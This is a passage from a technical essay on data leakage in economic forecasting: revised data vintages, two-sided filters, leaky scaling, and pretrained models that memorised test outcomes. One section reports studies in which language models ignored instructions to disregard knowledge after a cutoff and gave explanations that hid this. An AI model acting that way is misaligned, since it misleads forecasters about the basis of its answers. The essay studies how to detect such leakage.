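Part of the difference arose because the index's compilers sometimes replaced component series or changed their weights, and then recalculated the index for earlier years. Suppose that one component did not signal the 1974 recession in advance, so the compilers replaced it in 1975 with a series that would have. The recalculated index for 1973 then signals the recession. A model trained on data up to 1970 and tested on 1973 keeps the two periods in the right order, but its input includes a series chosen because it predicted the test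 outcome.

Robertson and Tallman (1998), in *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*, ran a similar comparison for 1986 to 1998. One model forecast industrial production from its own past, and the other also used the index. The table shows the second model's root mean squared error divided by the first's, so a value below 1 means the index reduced the error.

| Data | One month ahead | Two months ahead |
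|---|---|---|
| Revised index, revised production | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Index as first available, revised production | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Both as first available | 1.03 | 0.98 |

The errors that Robertson and Tallman report imply 1.02 instead of 1.03, which doesn't change the conclusion. Revisions to the index account for about half of the apparent 10 percent gain one month ahead. The rest disappeared when Robertson and Tallman also used the original production figures. That step changed the outcomes used for scoring as well as the inputs, so leakage may not explain the whole gain.

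Revised data do not always make the index look better. For GDP growth from 1977 to 1998, the ratio one quarter ahead was 0.89 with both revised and unrevised data.

The index also did better in later years. Heij and colleagues found that it reduced the mean squared error of real-time production forecasts by 7 to 15 percent between 1989 and 2009, which is a 4 to 8 percent reduction in the root mean squared error. They suggest that smaller revisions to production after 1989 may partly explain this. The evidence was weaker when they scored the forecasts against first-release figures. The gains were then significant only at the 10 percent level three and six months ahead, and were not significant one month ahead.

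Diebold and Rudebusch combined the original index with revised production data. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) argues that this mixture is unrealistic and hides the index's predictive value. A likely reason is that the revised data give the production-only model cleaner inputs than any forecaster had.

### One quarter of GDP through its releases

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. In the first, the bureau fills gaps in the source data with its own assumptions. Annual updates revise several recent years. About every five years, a comprehensive update can revise the whole history and change definitions.

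The three early figures given in the opening section for US growth in the first quarter of 2022 were not the last. All are annual rates:

| Published | Release | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Advance estimate | −1.4 |
| May 2022 | Second estimate | −1.5 |
| June 2022 | Third estimate | −1.6 |
| September 2022 | Annual update | −1.6 |
| September 2023 | Comprehensive update | −2.0 |
| September 2024 | Annual update | −1.0 |

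A researcher who recreates a forecast from August 2022 should give the model −1.6, because the 2024 figure would make the economy look stronger than it did at the time.

To get this right for every quarter, the researcher needs the full vintage for each forecast origin. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes an archive built for this purpose, which records the data as they stood on the 15th of the middle month of each quarter, starting in November 1965. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains output from the first quarter of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968. Collecting the data took about eight years, partly because old publications did not always say when a revision had come out.

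The archive continues online as the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. The St. Louis Fed runs a broader archive, ALFRED, which supplies a series as it stood on a chosen date. With either archive, the researcher loads a new vintage at each origin instead of adding one row to a single file.

Revisions can be large even for growth rates averaged over long periods. Croushore and Stark report that US business investment grew by 5.7 percent a year from late 1989 to late 1994 in the 1995 vintage, but by only 2.7 percent in the 1999 vintage. Much of the change came from a new method of adjusting for prices, which especially affected computers. Estimated growth in total output over the same years was revised down only from 2.3 to 1.9 percent.

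### The uneven end of a dataset

Publication lags differ, so the series in a real-time dataset end on different dates. On 15 May 2022, a forecaster had consumer prices and unemployment for April, industrial production for March, and GDP for the first quarter. A spreadsheet downloaded today has these gaps filled in. If its row for April 2022 includes industrial production, a forecast replayed as of mid-May will use a figure that had not yet been published.

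The publication lag also lengthens the forecast horizon. On 30 June 2005, the latest published GDP figure was for the first quarter, so a forecast for the third quarter was two steps ahead instead of one. The purge gap has to grow by one window to match. A forecaster who waits until the second-quarter figure comes out in late July avoids the extra step, but by then the third quarter has begun.

One way to fill the uneven end of a dataset is to forecast the missing values. Three of the ten indicators in the leading index arrive a month later than the rest. Since December 2000, the index has used estimates from a simple autoregression for their missing month, as Heij and colleagues explain. This causes no leakage because the estimates use only earlier data.

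Figures within a single vintage have also gone through different amounts of revision. Robertson and Tallman describe the GDP data available at the end of July 1988:

| Quarters covered | Source of the figures |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 1982 | Comprehensive revision, December 1985 |
| 1983 | Annual revision, July 1986 |
| 1984 | Annual revision, July 1987 |
| 1985 to the first quarter of 1988 | Annual revision, July 1988 |

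This vintage also included the advance estimate for the second quarter of 1988. A model trained on this vintage learns mostly from well-revised figures, but its forecast depends heavily on the newest and least reliable ones. Real forecasters face the same mismatch, so a realistic test should include it.

Robertson and Tallman point out that a forecaster in 1988 would have used the revised figures for 1983, not the ones first published. Combining the first release for every quarter therefore does not recreate the dataset that forecaster had.

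### Which figure counts as the outcome

The inputs have to come from the vintage available at the origin, but the outcome can come from any later one. Croushore and Stark measured how much the choice matters. They forecast average output growth over the next four quarters using an autoregression with four lags, starting in late 1965. These are the root mean squared errors, in percentage points:

| Figures used as the outcome | Real-time inputs | Revised inputs |
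|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Published one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last vintage before the next comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The choice of outcome changed the error by up to 19 percent, and the choice of inputs by less than 2 percent. Revised inputs did slightly worse, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Over separate five-year periods, the two kinds of input differed more, by about 0.2 points. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, still warn that using the latest data can make forecast errors look deceptively low.

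Forecast errors can be larger when measured against later figures. In Robertson and Tallman's one-quarter GDP forecasts, the model with the leading index had an error of 2.56 points against the bureau's third estimate and about 3.0 points against the July 1998 figures, which were more variable.

Economists disagree about which release of the data to judge forecasts against. Diebold and Rudebusch chose the final figures as the best measure of what happened. Robertson and Tallman prefer an early release, because no forecaster in 1981 could have known that the bureau would redefine real GDP in 1996, and clients will not wait years to judge a forecast. In their data, the bureau's advance estimate, published after the quarter had ended, typically differed from the third estimate by 0.75 points and from the July 1998 figure by 1.9. This supports their preference, because much of a model's error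 against late figures may come from changes that even the bureau did not foresee.

An early release is the better choice for most practical forecasting, while a later vintage makes more sense for studying how well a method tracks the economy itself. Researchers should choose between them before seeing the results, since the choice can change which model performs best.

### How much of the output gap comes from later data

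The output gap is the percentage distance between output and its trend. A positive gap suggests an overheating economy, so forecasters often use it to predict inflation. Nobody observes the trend directly, and estimates of it change as new data arrive, whichever method is used.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, separated the causes of those changes. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they estimated the US gap in up to four ways:

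| Estimate | Output figures | Quarters used for the gap | Model parameters fitted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | As published then | Up to that quarter | Data up to that quarter |
| Quasi-real | As published in 2000 | Up to that quarter | Data up to that quarter |
| Quasi-final | As published in 2000 | Up to that quarter | Whole sample |
| Final | As published in 2000 | Whole sample | Whole sample |

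The difference between the first two estimates is the effect of data revisions. The difference between the quasi-real and quasi-final estimates is the effect of re-estimating the parameters, and the difference between the quasi-final and final estimates is the effect of using later quarters.

They applied this to several methods. The Hodrick-Prescott filter draws a smooth trend and has no parameters to estimate, so it skips the quasi-final step. The Harvey-Clark and Watson models estimate how the trend and the cycle behave. Trend growth can drift in the Harvey-Clark model but is constant in the Watson model. The Kuttner model adds inflation data to the Watson model. The table gives the root mean square of each change, in percentage points of output:

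| Method | Total revision | Revised figures | New parameters | Later quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.83 | 0.66 | None | 1.60 |
| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 |

The columns do not add up to the total because the root mean square is not additive and the changes can partly cancel.

With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, adding later quarters changed the estimated gap more than twice as much as revising the earlier figures did. The total revision was larger than the final gap's standard deviation of 1.65 points, and the real-time gap had the wrong sign in 41 percent of quarters. In the Watson and Kuttner models, re-estimating the parameters caused the largest part of the revision, because trend growth slowed over the sample while both models assumed it was constant.

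Data revision did matter in Gerlach-Smets, another model that uses inflation, where it contributed 2.05 points, about as much as the new parameters. Estimates that drew on expert judgement were also heavily revised. Federal Reserve staff estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a typical revision of 2.84 points, larger than the gap's standard deviation of 2.44 points.

The later quarters also affect forecasting tests. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many output gaps seemed quite useful for predicting inflation when estimated with hindsight, but did much less well when estimated in real time.

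### Why the Hodrick-Prescott filter looks ahead

The filter chooses the trend τ that minimises

Σ(*y*ₜ − τₜ)² + 1600 Σ(τₜ₊₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₋₁)²,

where *y* is the logarithm of quarterly output. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope. The number 1600 is the usual setting for quarterly data.

The solution makes each trend value a weighted average of the whole series. In the middle of a long series, the quarter itself gets about 6 percent of the weight, and earlier and later quarters get 47 percent each. Economists call such a filter two-sided. At the end of the series there are no later quarters, so the newest quarter gets about 20 percent of the weight and earlier ones get the rest. As new quarters arrive, the weights shift and the estimated trend changes, even if nobody revises the data.

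Suppose that output grows along a straight line throughout a long training period, then falls permanently 5 percent below that line in the first test quarter. Filtering only the training data gives a gap of zero throughout. Filtering the whole series pulls the trend down before output falls, because later quarters have 47 percent of the weight in the trend for the last training quarter. The gap in that quarter becomes 0.47 × 5, or about 2.4 percent, and the gap a year earlier is 1.3 percent.

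The model's inputs would then show the economy overheating just before the slump, although the data available at the time did not. Orphanides and van Norden found a similar pattern around actual business-cycle peaks, where the real-time Hodrick-Prescott gap averaged 2.4 points below the final one.

Filtering the training period separately protects the test data, but the gap for 1990 would still depend on output in 1991, which may be the target of a training window. The model could learn to rely on a signal that will be missing when it makes a real forecast. It is safer to rerun the filter for every quarter, using only the data up to that quarter, and keep the last value each time. For the 182 training quarters in the earlier example, that means at most 182 quick calculations.

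### What a scaler can give away

A scaler fitted on the whole series uses test-period values in its mean and standard deviation, which can lower the measured error. In an invented example, quarterly inflation is 1, 2, 3 and 2 percent in the training period and 6 and 7 percent in the test period. A model with no intercept forecasts the next quarter as half of the latest scaled value, converted back to percent. With a scaler fitted only on the training values, the test forecasts are 2 and 4 percent, and the mean absolute error is 3.5 percentage points. With a scaler fitted on all six values, the forecasts are 2.75 and 4.75 percent, and the error falls to 2.75 points.

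| | Scaler fitted on training quarters | Scaler fitted on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 2.22 |
| Last training value after scaling | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| Forecast for the first test quarter (actual 6) | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Forecast for the second test quarter (actual 7) | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Root mean squared error | 3.54 | 2.80 |

The leak reduces the error by 21 percent because the model pulls its forecasts towards a mean that already includes the inflation surge.

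The effect depends on the model. An ordinary regression with an intercept gives identical forecasts with either scaler, because its coefficients adjust. In a penalised regression, the standard deviation affects how strongly the penalty acts on each input. Neural networks can also be affected, because their training depends on the scale of the data.

Leaky scaling can make any model look better if the researcher reports errors in scaled units. A three-point error is 4.2 standard deviations with the first scaler but 1.4 with the second.

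### Four other preparation steps

Principal components summarise many series in a few weighted combinations. If the weights are calculated on the whole sample, movements in the test period affect how much weight each series gets. One extreme month can have a large effect. If a series moves ten standard deviations in April 2020, that month contributes as much to its variance as 100 ordinary months.

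Forecasters can avoid this by recalculating the components at each origin. They also need to refit the forecasting equation, because a component's sign can flip from one calculation to the next. The method can still work well under these conditions. Heij and colleagues used real-time data to forecast industrial production with principal components, and reduced the mean squared error by 12 to 20 percent.

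**Imputation.** Filling a gap with the average of the values on either side uses data from after the gap. For example, the US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the household survey. The rates first published for September and November were 4.4 and 4.6 percent. Averaging them gives 4.5 percent for October, which includes half the rise that a forecaster in October would have been trying to predict. Carrying the September figure forward gives 4.4 percent and uses no later data.

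**Seasonal adjustment.** Statistical agencies estimate the seasonal pattern from several years of data and re-estimate it as new years arrive. In February 2023, new seasonal factors revised the monthly change in US consumer prices for December 2022 from −0.1 to +0.1 percent, while the unadjusted index stayed the same. Forecasters can use the adjusted series from the vintage available at the forecast origin, or adjust the original data themselves using only observations up to that origin.

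**Decomposition.** Some forecasters split a series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, then give the parts to a model as separate inputs. A centred three-quarter average shows how badly this can go wrong. In the unemployment series from the opening example, the values for quarters 5, 6 and 7 are 5.4, 5.8 and 6.1. The trend for quarter 6 is their average, 5.77. A model that receives this trend along with the values for quarters 5 and 6 can calculate the next value exactly:

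3 × trend − 5.8 − 5.4 = 6.1.

A linear regression would find this rule and appear to forecast perfectly. Longer averages and smoother filters combine values from more future quarters, so they usually reveal less about any single one.

### Which steps do the most harm

No single experiment compares all these leaks on the same data, so this ranking combines measured results with the arithmetic above:

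| Step | Likely harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided filter or decomposition on the whole series | High | Later quarters moved the Hodrick-Prescott gap by about as much as its own standard deviation, and a centred average can reveal the target exactly |
| Index redefined after the fact | Moderate to high | Revisions to the leading index supplied about half of an apparent 10 percent gain for industrial production, but no gain disappeared for GDP one quarter ahead |
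| Scaling on the whole series | None to moderate | 21 percent in an invented example with a sharp rise in inflation, zero for an ordinary regression with an intercept |
| Revised figures for output itself | Usually low | Less than 2 percent for a simple autoregression, with larger differences in some five-year periods |
| Principal components, imputation and seasonal adjustment | Uncertain | No direct measurement of the leak, though imputing a value next to the target could do serious harm |

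A simple check can find most preprocessing leaks. The forecaster deletes everything after a chosen origin, reruns the preparation code and compares the inputs for the remaining dates with those from the full run. Any value that changes depends on later data. This will not find revisions or redefinitions, because they are already in the downloaded file, so the forecaster also needs to repeat the check with an archived vintage.

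## Pretrained models that have already seen the test period

A split date separates training from testing only if the forecaster controls all of the training. Suppose a forecaster tests a pretrained model released in 2025 on the quarterly example's test period, 2015Q2 to 2024Q4, and gives it only the figures available at each forecast origin. The model's developers may still have trained it on data that run to 2024. Moving the split date or widening the purge gap does not help, because neither changes the model's weights.

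Even slight contamination can look like skill. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write a contaminated forecast as

μ + γ*L*ε.

Here μ is the best possible forecast at the origin and ε is the later surprise. *L* is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how strongly that memory affects the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Memorisation shrinks the error from ε to (1 − γ*L*)ε, so if γ*L* is 0.03, the root mean squared error falls by 3 percent.

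### Series in the training data

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on many series from different fields, such as weather, sales and electricity use. It then forecasts a new series from that series' past values without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data include the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where they include only closely related series. For example, a developer might leave out US employment but include Canadian employment and US industrial production. All three fell sharply in early 2020, so a model trained on the other two may reproduce the fall in US employment.

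Prior training on the test data can make a model's error much lower. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark with three test datasets that some of the models had already been trained on. It reports that those models had a 47 to 184 percent lower mean squared error than the best models that had not seen the data. An error cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the figures probably mean that the other models' errors were 47 to 184 percent higher. That would make the errors of the models that had seen the data 32 to 65 percent lower, though some of the gap may reflect better models.

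*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* cites an experiment on indirect leakage that compared a small network's error when trained with and without correlated series from the same dates. The error changed by about 12 percent on average.

Forecasters often cannot check what data a model was trained on. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested had no published cutoff date for their training data. Among the models whose training observations could be counted, economic and financial series made up at most 0.09 percent of the total, except in one model, where they made up about 1 percent.

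A small share is not very reassuring when the training set is so large. TimesFM, one of the larger models, trained on about 100 billion observations, and 0.09 percent of that would be 90 million, while the whole of FRED-MD has about 100,000. A better argument in the same paper is that widespread contamination should have improved many models at once, yet most did no better than the standard econometric benchmark.

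### MACROCAST, a model built for real-time tests

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar designed MACROCAST to avoid two kinds of leakage. Temporal contamination occurs when a model has trained on the outcomes it later forecasts. Revision bias occurs when it has trained on revised figures that nobody had at the forecast origin.

MACROCAST has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, the strongest rival in their comparison. They trained it in two stages:

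1. **Pretraining on artificial series.** They generated about ten million series with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and changes of regime. The network learned to forecast the later part of each series from the earlier part. This took about 28 hours on one graphics processor and used no economic data.
2. **Fine-tuning on each vintage.** At each monthly origin, they took FRED-MD as published at the time and fitted factor models, vector autoregressions and simple autoregressions to it. They simulated 1,200 artificial histories from those models, each 400 months long, and made another 900 by joining randomly chosen stretches of the vintage itself. They then trained the pretrained network further on these 2,100 histories.

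The simulations are needed because one vintage contains too little data to train a neural network. Fitting the simulation model to the correct vintage protects against leakage. If the model were fitted to today's revised data, its simulations would carry later information into the training set.

Each fine-tuning run takes nine minutes. There are 305 monthly vintages from August 1999 to December 2024, so fine-tuning for the whole test would take about 46 hours, plus the time to fit the models and run the simulations. Doing the same with a much larger network would be impractical for most institutions.

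The test covers 123 series. *MACROCAST* measures errors against the figures published about six months after each target month, and excludes targets from January to June 2020. The benchmark is an AR(1), which forecasts a series from its latest value. The table gives the median ratio of each model's root mean squared error to the benchmark's, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
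|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80 percent of combinations of series and horizon, and for 86 percent of series one month ahead. Gains were typically small, but the gain for employment one month ahead was 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chronos-2. Most of the advantage came around recessions. For the federal funds rate, MACROCAST did well in 2008 and 2009 but did worse than the AR(1) when interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023.

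These results show that a small model can compete without training on data from the test period, but they do not isolate how much leakage helped Chronos-2. The two models also differ in size, design and training, and only MACROCAST was fine-tuned on economic data. Leaving out early 2020 also removes the months when memorised outcomes would have helped most.

One month ahead, Chronos-2 reduced the error for unemployment by 19 percent, while MACROCAST reduced it by only 4 percent. But the vector autoregression, fitted only on the vintages, also achieved 19 percent, so leakage is not needed to explain the result. The role of leakage is less clear for housing. A year ahead, Chronos-2 reduced the typical error by 24 percent and MACROCAST reduced it by 8 percent, while the other two leakage-free models did worse than the AR(1). The developers suggest that the larger models' broader training data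 may explain part of their advantage there.

They also admit two small departures from a true real-time test. They took the transformation for each series, and part of the list of series to exclude, from research that used the full revised sample. They also used generators of artificial series designed by other researchers, who knew about the crises of 2008 and 2020. No later figures entered the training through either route, but the claim to have ruled out leakage "entirely" is slightly too strong.

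### Telling a language model to forget

Language models learn from text that includes economic figures and later explanations of them. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower squared errors than a survey of professional forecasters at most horizons. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) points out that the model's training period covered 2019 to 2023, the years it was forecasting.

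Researchers often deal with this by telling the model to ignore anything after the forecast origin. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models follow that instruction:

1. Give the model the latest interest rate, GDP growth and inflation for a past date. For 15 May 2005, these were 3.0, 3.6 and 3.5 percent.
2. Tell it to use no other knowledge from after 15 May 2002, three years earlier, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. Collect 100 answers.
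3. Repeat this with the same figures and the same cutoff, but say that today is 15 February 2030. Collect another 100 answers.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If the model follows the instruction, the two sets should look alike, since the figures are the same and the model should use no other information about either date.

The test covered Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. Each model forecast inflation, GDP growth and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and all three failed the test for every variable. After correction for testing 80 dates, every p-value was at most 0.00008.

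The largest differences were around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, GDP growth was 0.8 percent, inflation 3.7 percent and the interest rate 1 percent. When given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts than when given the fake date. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned financial stress and interest-rate cuts from after the 2005 cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted a recession even when its explanations did not mention such events, so reading a model's explanations is not a reliable way to find leakage.

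A model can fail this test without having used the outcome. A forecaster in November 2008 already knew about the financial crisis, so a model that ignores the 2005 cutoff may be using only information that was public at the forecast origin. Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to later events in the answers they read.

Their second test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, as in an ordinary replayed forecast. All three models failed this test too. In one answer dated August 2008, Qwen3 used the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which is clear leakage. In other cases, the model may have had more information about the economy in 2008 than it could have about the economy in 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. A model's information about current conditions becomes outdated after its release, so its past accuracy may not continue.

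A model might also react to the date itself. One test of this set the cutoff to August 2025 and compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but these differences were mostly much smaller than those between real and fake dates.

### Asking for the outcome with only a date

Gao and colleagues tested memory more directly. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether a named company's share price rose or fell on a given date. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They measured memorisation as the total probability it assigned to "up" and "down".

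On 29 July 2020, news of a government loan sent Kodak's shares up by more than 300 percent. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for that day. It was given no news, so the answer could only have come from its training.

The training data end in December 2023. For dates from 2012 to 2023, the measure was at least 0.95 in about 23 percent of cases. In 7,806 queries about 2024, it never reached 0.0001.

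This shows that the model answers confidently only about dates its training covered, but not that those answers improve its forecasts. Gao and colleagues therefore asked it to judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a share price. Its judgements predicted the next day's return better when the memorisation measure was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure strengthened the relationship by about 32 percent. The effect was not significant in 2024, though that sample was a twelfth as large.

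Arunkumar and colleagues used a similar method for US GDP. For each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave models only the date and asked whether growth was above 2 percent. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recall gives 1.

Their comparison group was ChronoGPT, a family of small language models that each trained only on text from before a fixed date.

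| Model | Outcomes its training could include | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the version that ends the year before each question's date | None | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, version ending in 2011 | Those published by 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, version ending in 2024 | Almost all | 0.64 |
| Seven modern open models | Most | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The version ending in 2011 scored about 0.6 on later quarters, which it could not have known. A score above 0.5 therefore does not prove memory, because a model's general assumptions about dates can happen to match the economy. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than the first row, which is good evidence that they had memorised something about past growth. But none was significantly better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after correcting for multiple comparisons. The data also could not show whether the models remembered individual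 quarters or only which years were strong.

Arunkumar and colleagues then measured whether this memory improved real-time estimates of GDP growth. Each language model processed Federal Reserve statements and minutes, and a regression combined its output with economic data. Replacing ChronoGPT versions whose training data could not have included the outcomes with models whose data could have changed the error by between −3.4 and +0.9 percent. With 50 quarters, the smallest differences the test could reliably detect were 8.8 to 13.1 percent, so it cannot show whether memory helped. The regression without text also did no better than the average of past growth.

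### Evidence that accuracy is not only recall

In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether economic news would strengthen or weaken a currency. Izadyar gave it the actual, previous and expected values for each of 174,820 releases from 1996 to 2024, but no dates. A strategy of buying the two currencies with the best recent news and selling the two with the worst had an annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its volatility) above 0.7.

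Izadyar used four tests to check whether memory explained the result:

- **Guessing the year.** GPT-4o tried to name the year of each release. It was right about 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for random guesses among 29 years.
- **Comparing cutoffs.** GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023. The gap between their readings did not change significantly after 2021. This is weak evidence, because the test compares the average level of the readings, not their accuracy, over only about two years.
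- **Recalling correlations.** GPT-4o tried 1,000 times per case to state the past correlation between inflation or unemployment and a currency's return in the following month. Its answers varied widely and their averages missed the true values.
- **Trading on memory.** GPT-4o said whether each currency had risen or fallen in each past month, and Izadyar built a portfolio from those answers. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, but its returns did not explain those of the news strategy.

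The fourth test is the most convincing. The portfolio did well from 2008 to 2023 but was roughly flat after the training cutoff, which shows that the model had memorised many currency movements. The news strategy still earned a return that this memory could not account for, so its accuracy probably did not come only from recalling individual outcomes.

The tests do not rule out more general hindsight. A model that reads a 1997 inflation report may apply lessons about central banks that economists learned later. Izadyar also tried measuring recent news over periods of 1 to 60 months, and the strongest results came from periods of 36 months or more. A trader in 1996 could not have known that those periods would work best.

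### What each remedy removes and leaves

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test only after the training cutoff | Memorised outcomes | Too few outcomes for a reliable test |
| Mask dates and names | The most obvious cues for recall | Figures that reveal the date, and general hindsight |
| Train models on dated text | Text from after the cutoff | Smaller, weaker models |
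| Register forecasts in advance | Memorised outcomes, and choices made after seeing the results | A long wait, and failures that nobody registered |

**Testing after the cutoff.** The table counts the full quarters from the end of a model's training, or from its release, to the end of 2026Q3.

| Training end or release date | Full quarters available | Separate four-quarter outcomes |
|---|---|---|
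| December 2023, as for Llama-3.3-70B | 11 | 2 |
| August 2025, about when the models in the fake date tests came out | 4 | 1 |
| October 2026 | 0 | 0 |

If the errors varied as much as in Arunkumar and colleagues' test, 11 quarters would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 19 to 28 percent or more. Detecting the largest gain they measured, 3.4 percent, would take at least 84 years of quarterly data, and the model would be long out of date by then. The wait for unseen data would also start again with each new model, because its training data may include the quarters used to test the last one.

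A model's release date is a safer starting point for the test period than its stated training cutoff, which may be inaccurate. Web search can give the model recent context, but if a researcher reruns the forecast later, the search may return pages written after the outcome. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) adds that a clean later period does not remove a model's familiarity with the type of data. That familiarity is a fair advantage if the forecaster will use the model on similar series, but the score may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

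Masking dates keeps the full historical sample, but unusual figures can still identify the period. A 10-percentage-point rise in US unemployment in one month can only be April 2020. Gao and colleagues cite research in which models recalled economic figures despite masking and instructions to respect a cutoff. Masking can also remove information that a forecaster could properly have used, such as which country the data describe.

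In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each yearly data cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so no model saw a page collected after its cutoff. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

They also had to avoid leakage when teaching the models to follow instructions, because existing question-and-answer sets may contain later knowledge. They used a recent language model to write new questions and answers from each year's pages, but allowed it to use only content from the source page and simple connecting words.

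In a test on share prices, a one-standard-deviation difference in the dated models' judgements of news headlines predicted a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. When the 2024 version was applied to all years, the predicted difference was 0.330 points, about 17 percent larger. This is evidence that memory helps in predicting share prices, but the test did not measure how much it helps with GDP or inflation.

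The main drawback of dated models is that they are far smaller than the language models most people use, so their results may not apply to larger ones. A yearly cutoff also excludes some information that was available at the time of the forecast. For example, a model whose training text ends in December 2018 lacks almost a year of text that could legitimately inform a forecast for December 2019.

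Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, suggest an alternative that keeps the large model and needs less computation. They train one small model on text to forget and another on text to retain, then use the difference between their predictions to adjust the large model's output. The adjustment reduced the large model's recall of company mergers, but it can remove only what the chosen text covers, and it sometimes fails when the models format their answers differently. They did not test it on macroeconomic forecasts.

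**Registered forecasts.** A forecaster can publish a forecast, along with the exact model, prompt and data, before the outcome is known. This is the strongest protection because it also prevents someone from trying several prompts on a recent quarter and reporting the best result. Publishing in advance also keeps poor forecasts on the record, as happened with Schorfheide and Song's April 2020 forecast for unemployment, which stayed alongside the better ones that followed.

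Registration produces only four GDP outcomes a year, or twelve for a monthly series. As with the 23 countries, forecasting many series at once adds less information than the number of series suggests. The forecaster also has to register every version of the model they intend to compare and keep using those same versions. This may be impossible if the provider withdraws one.
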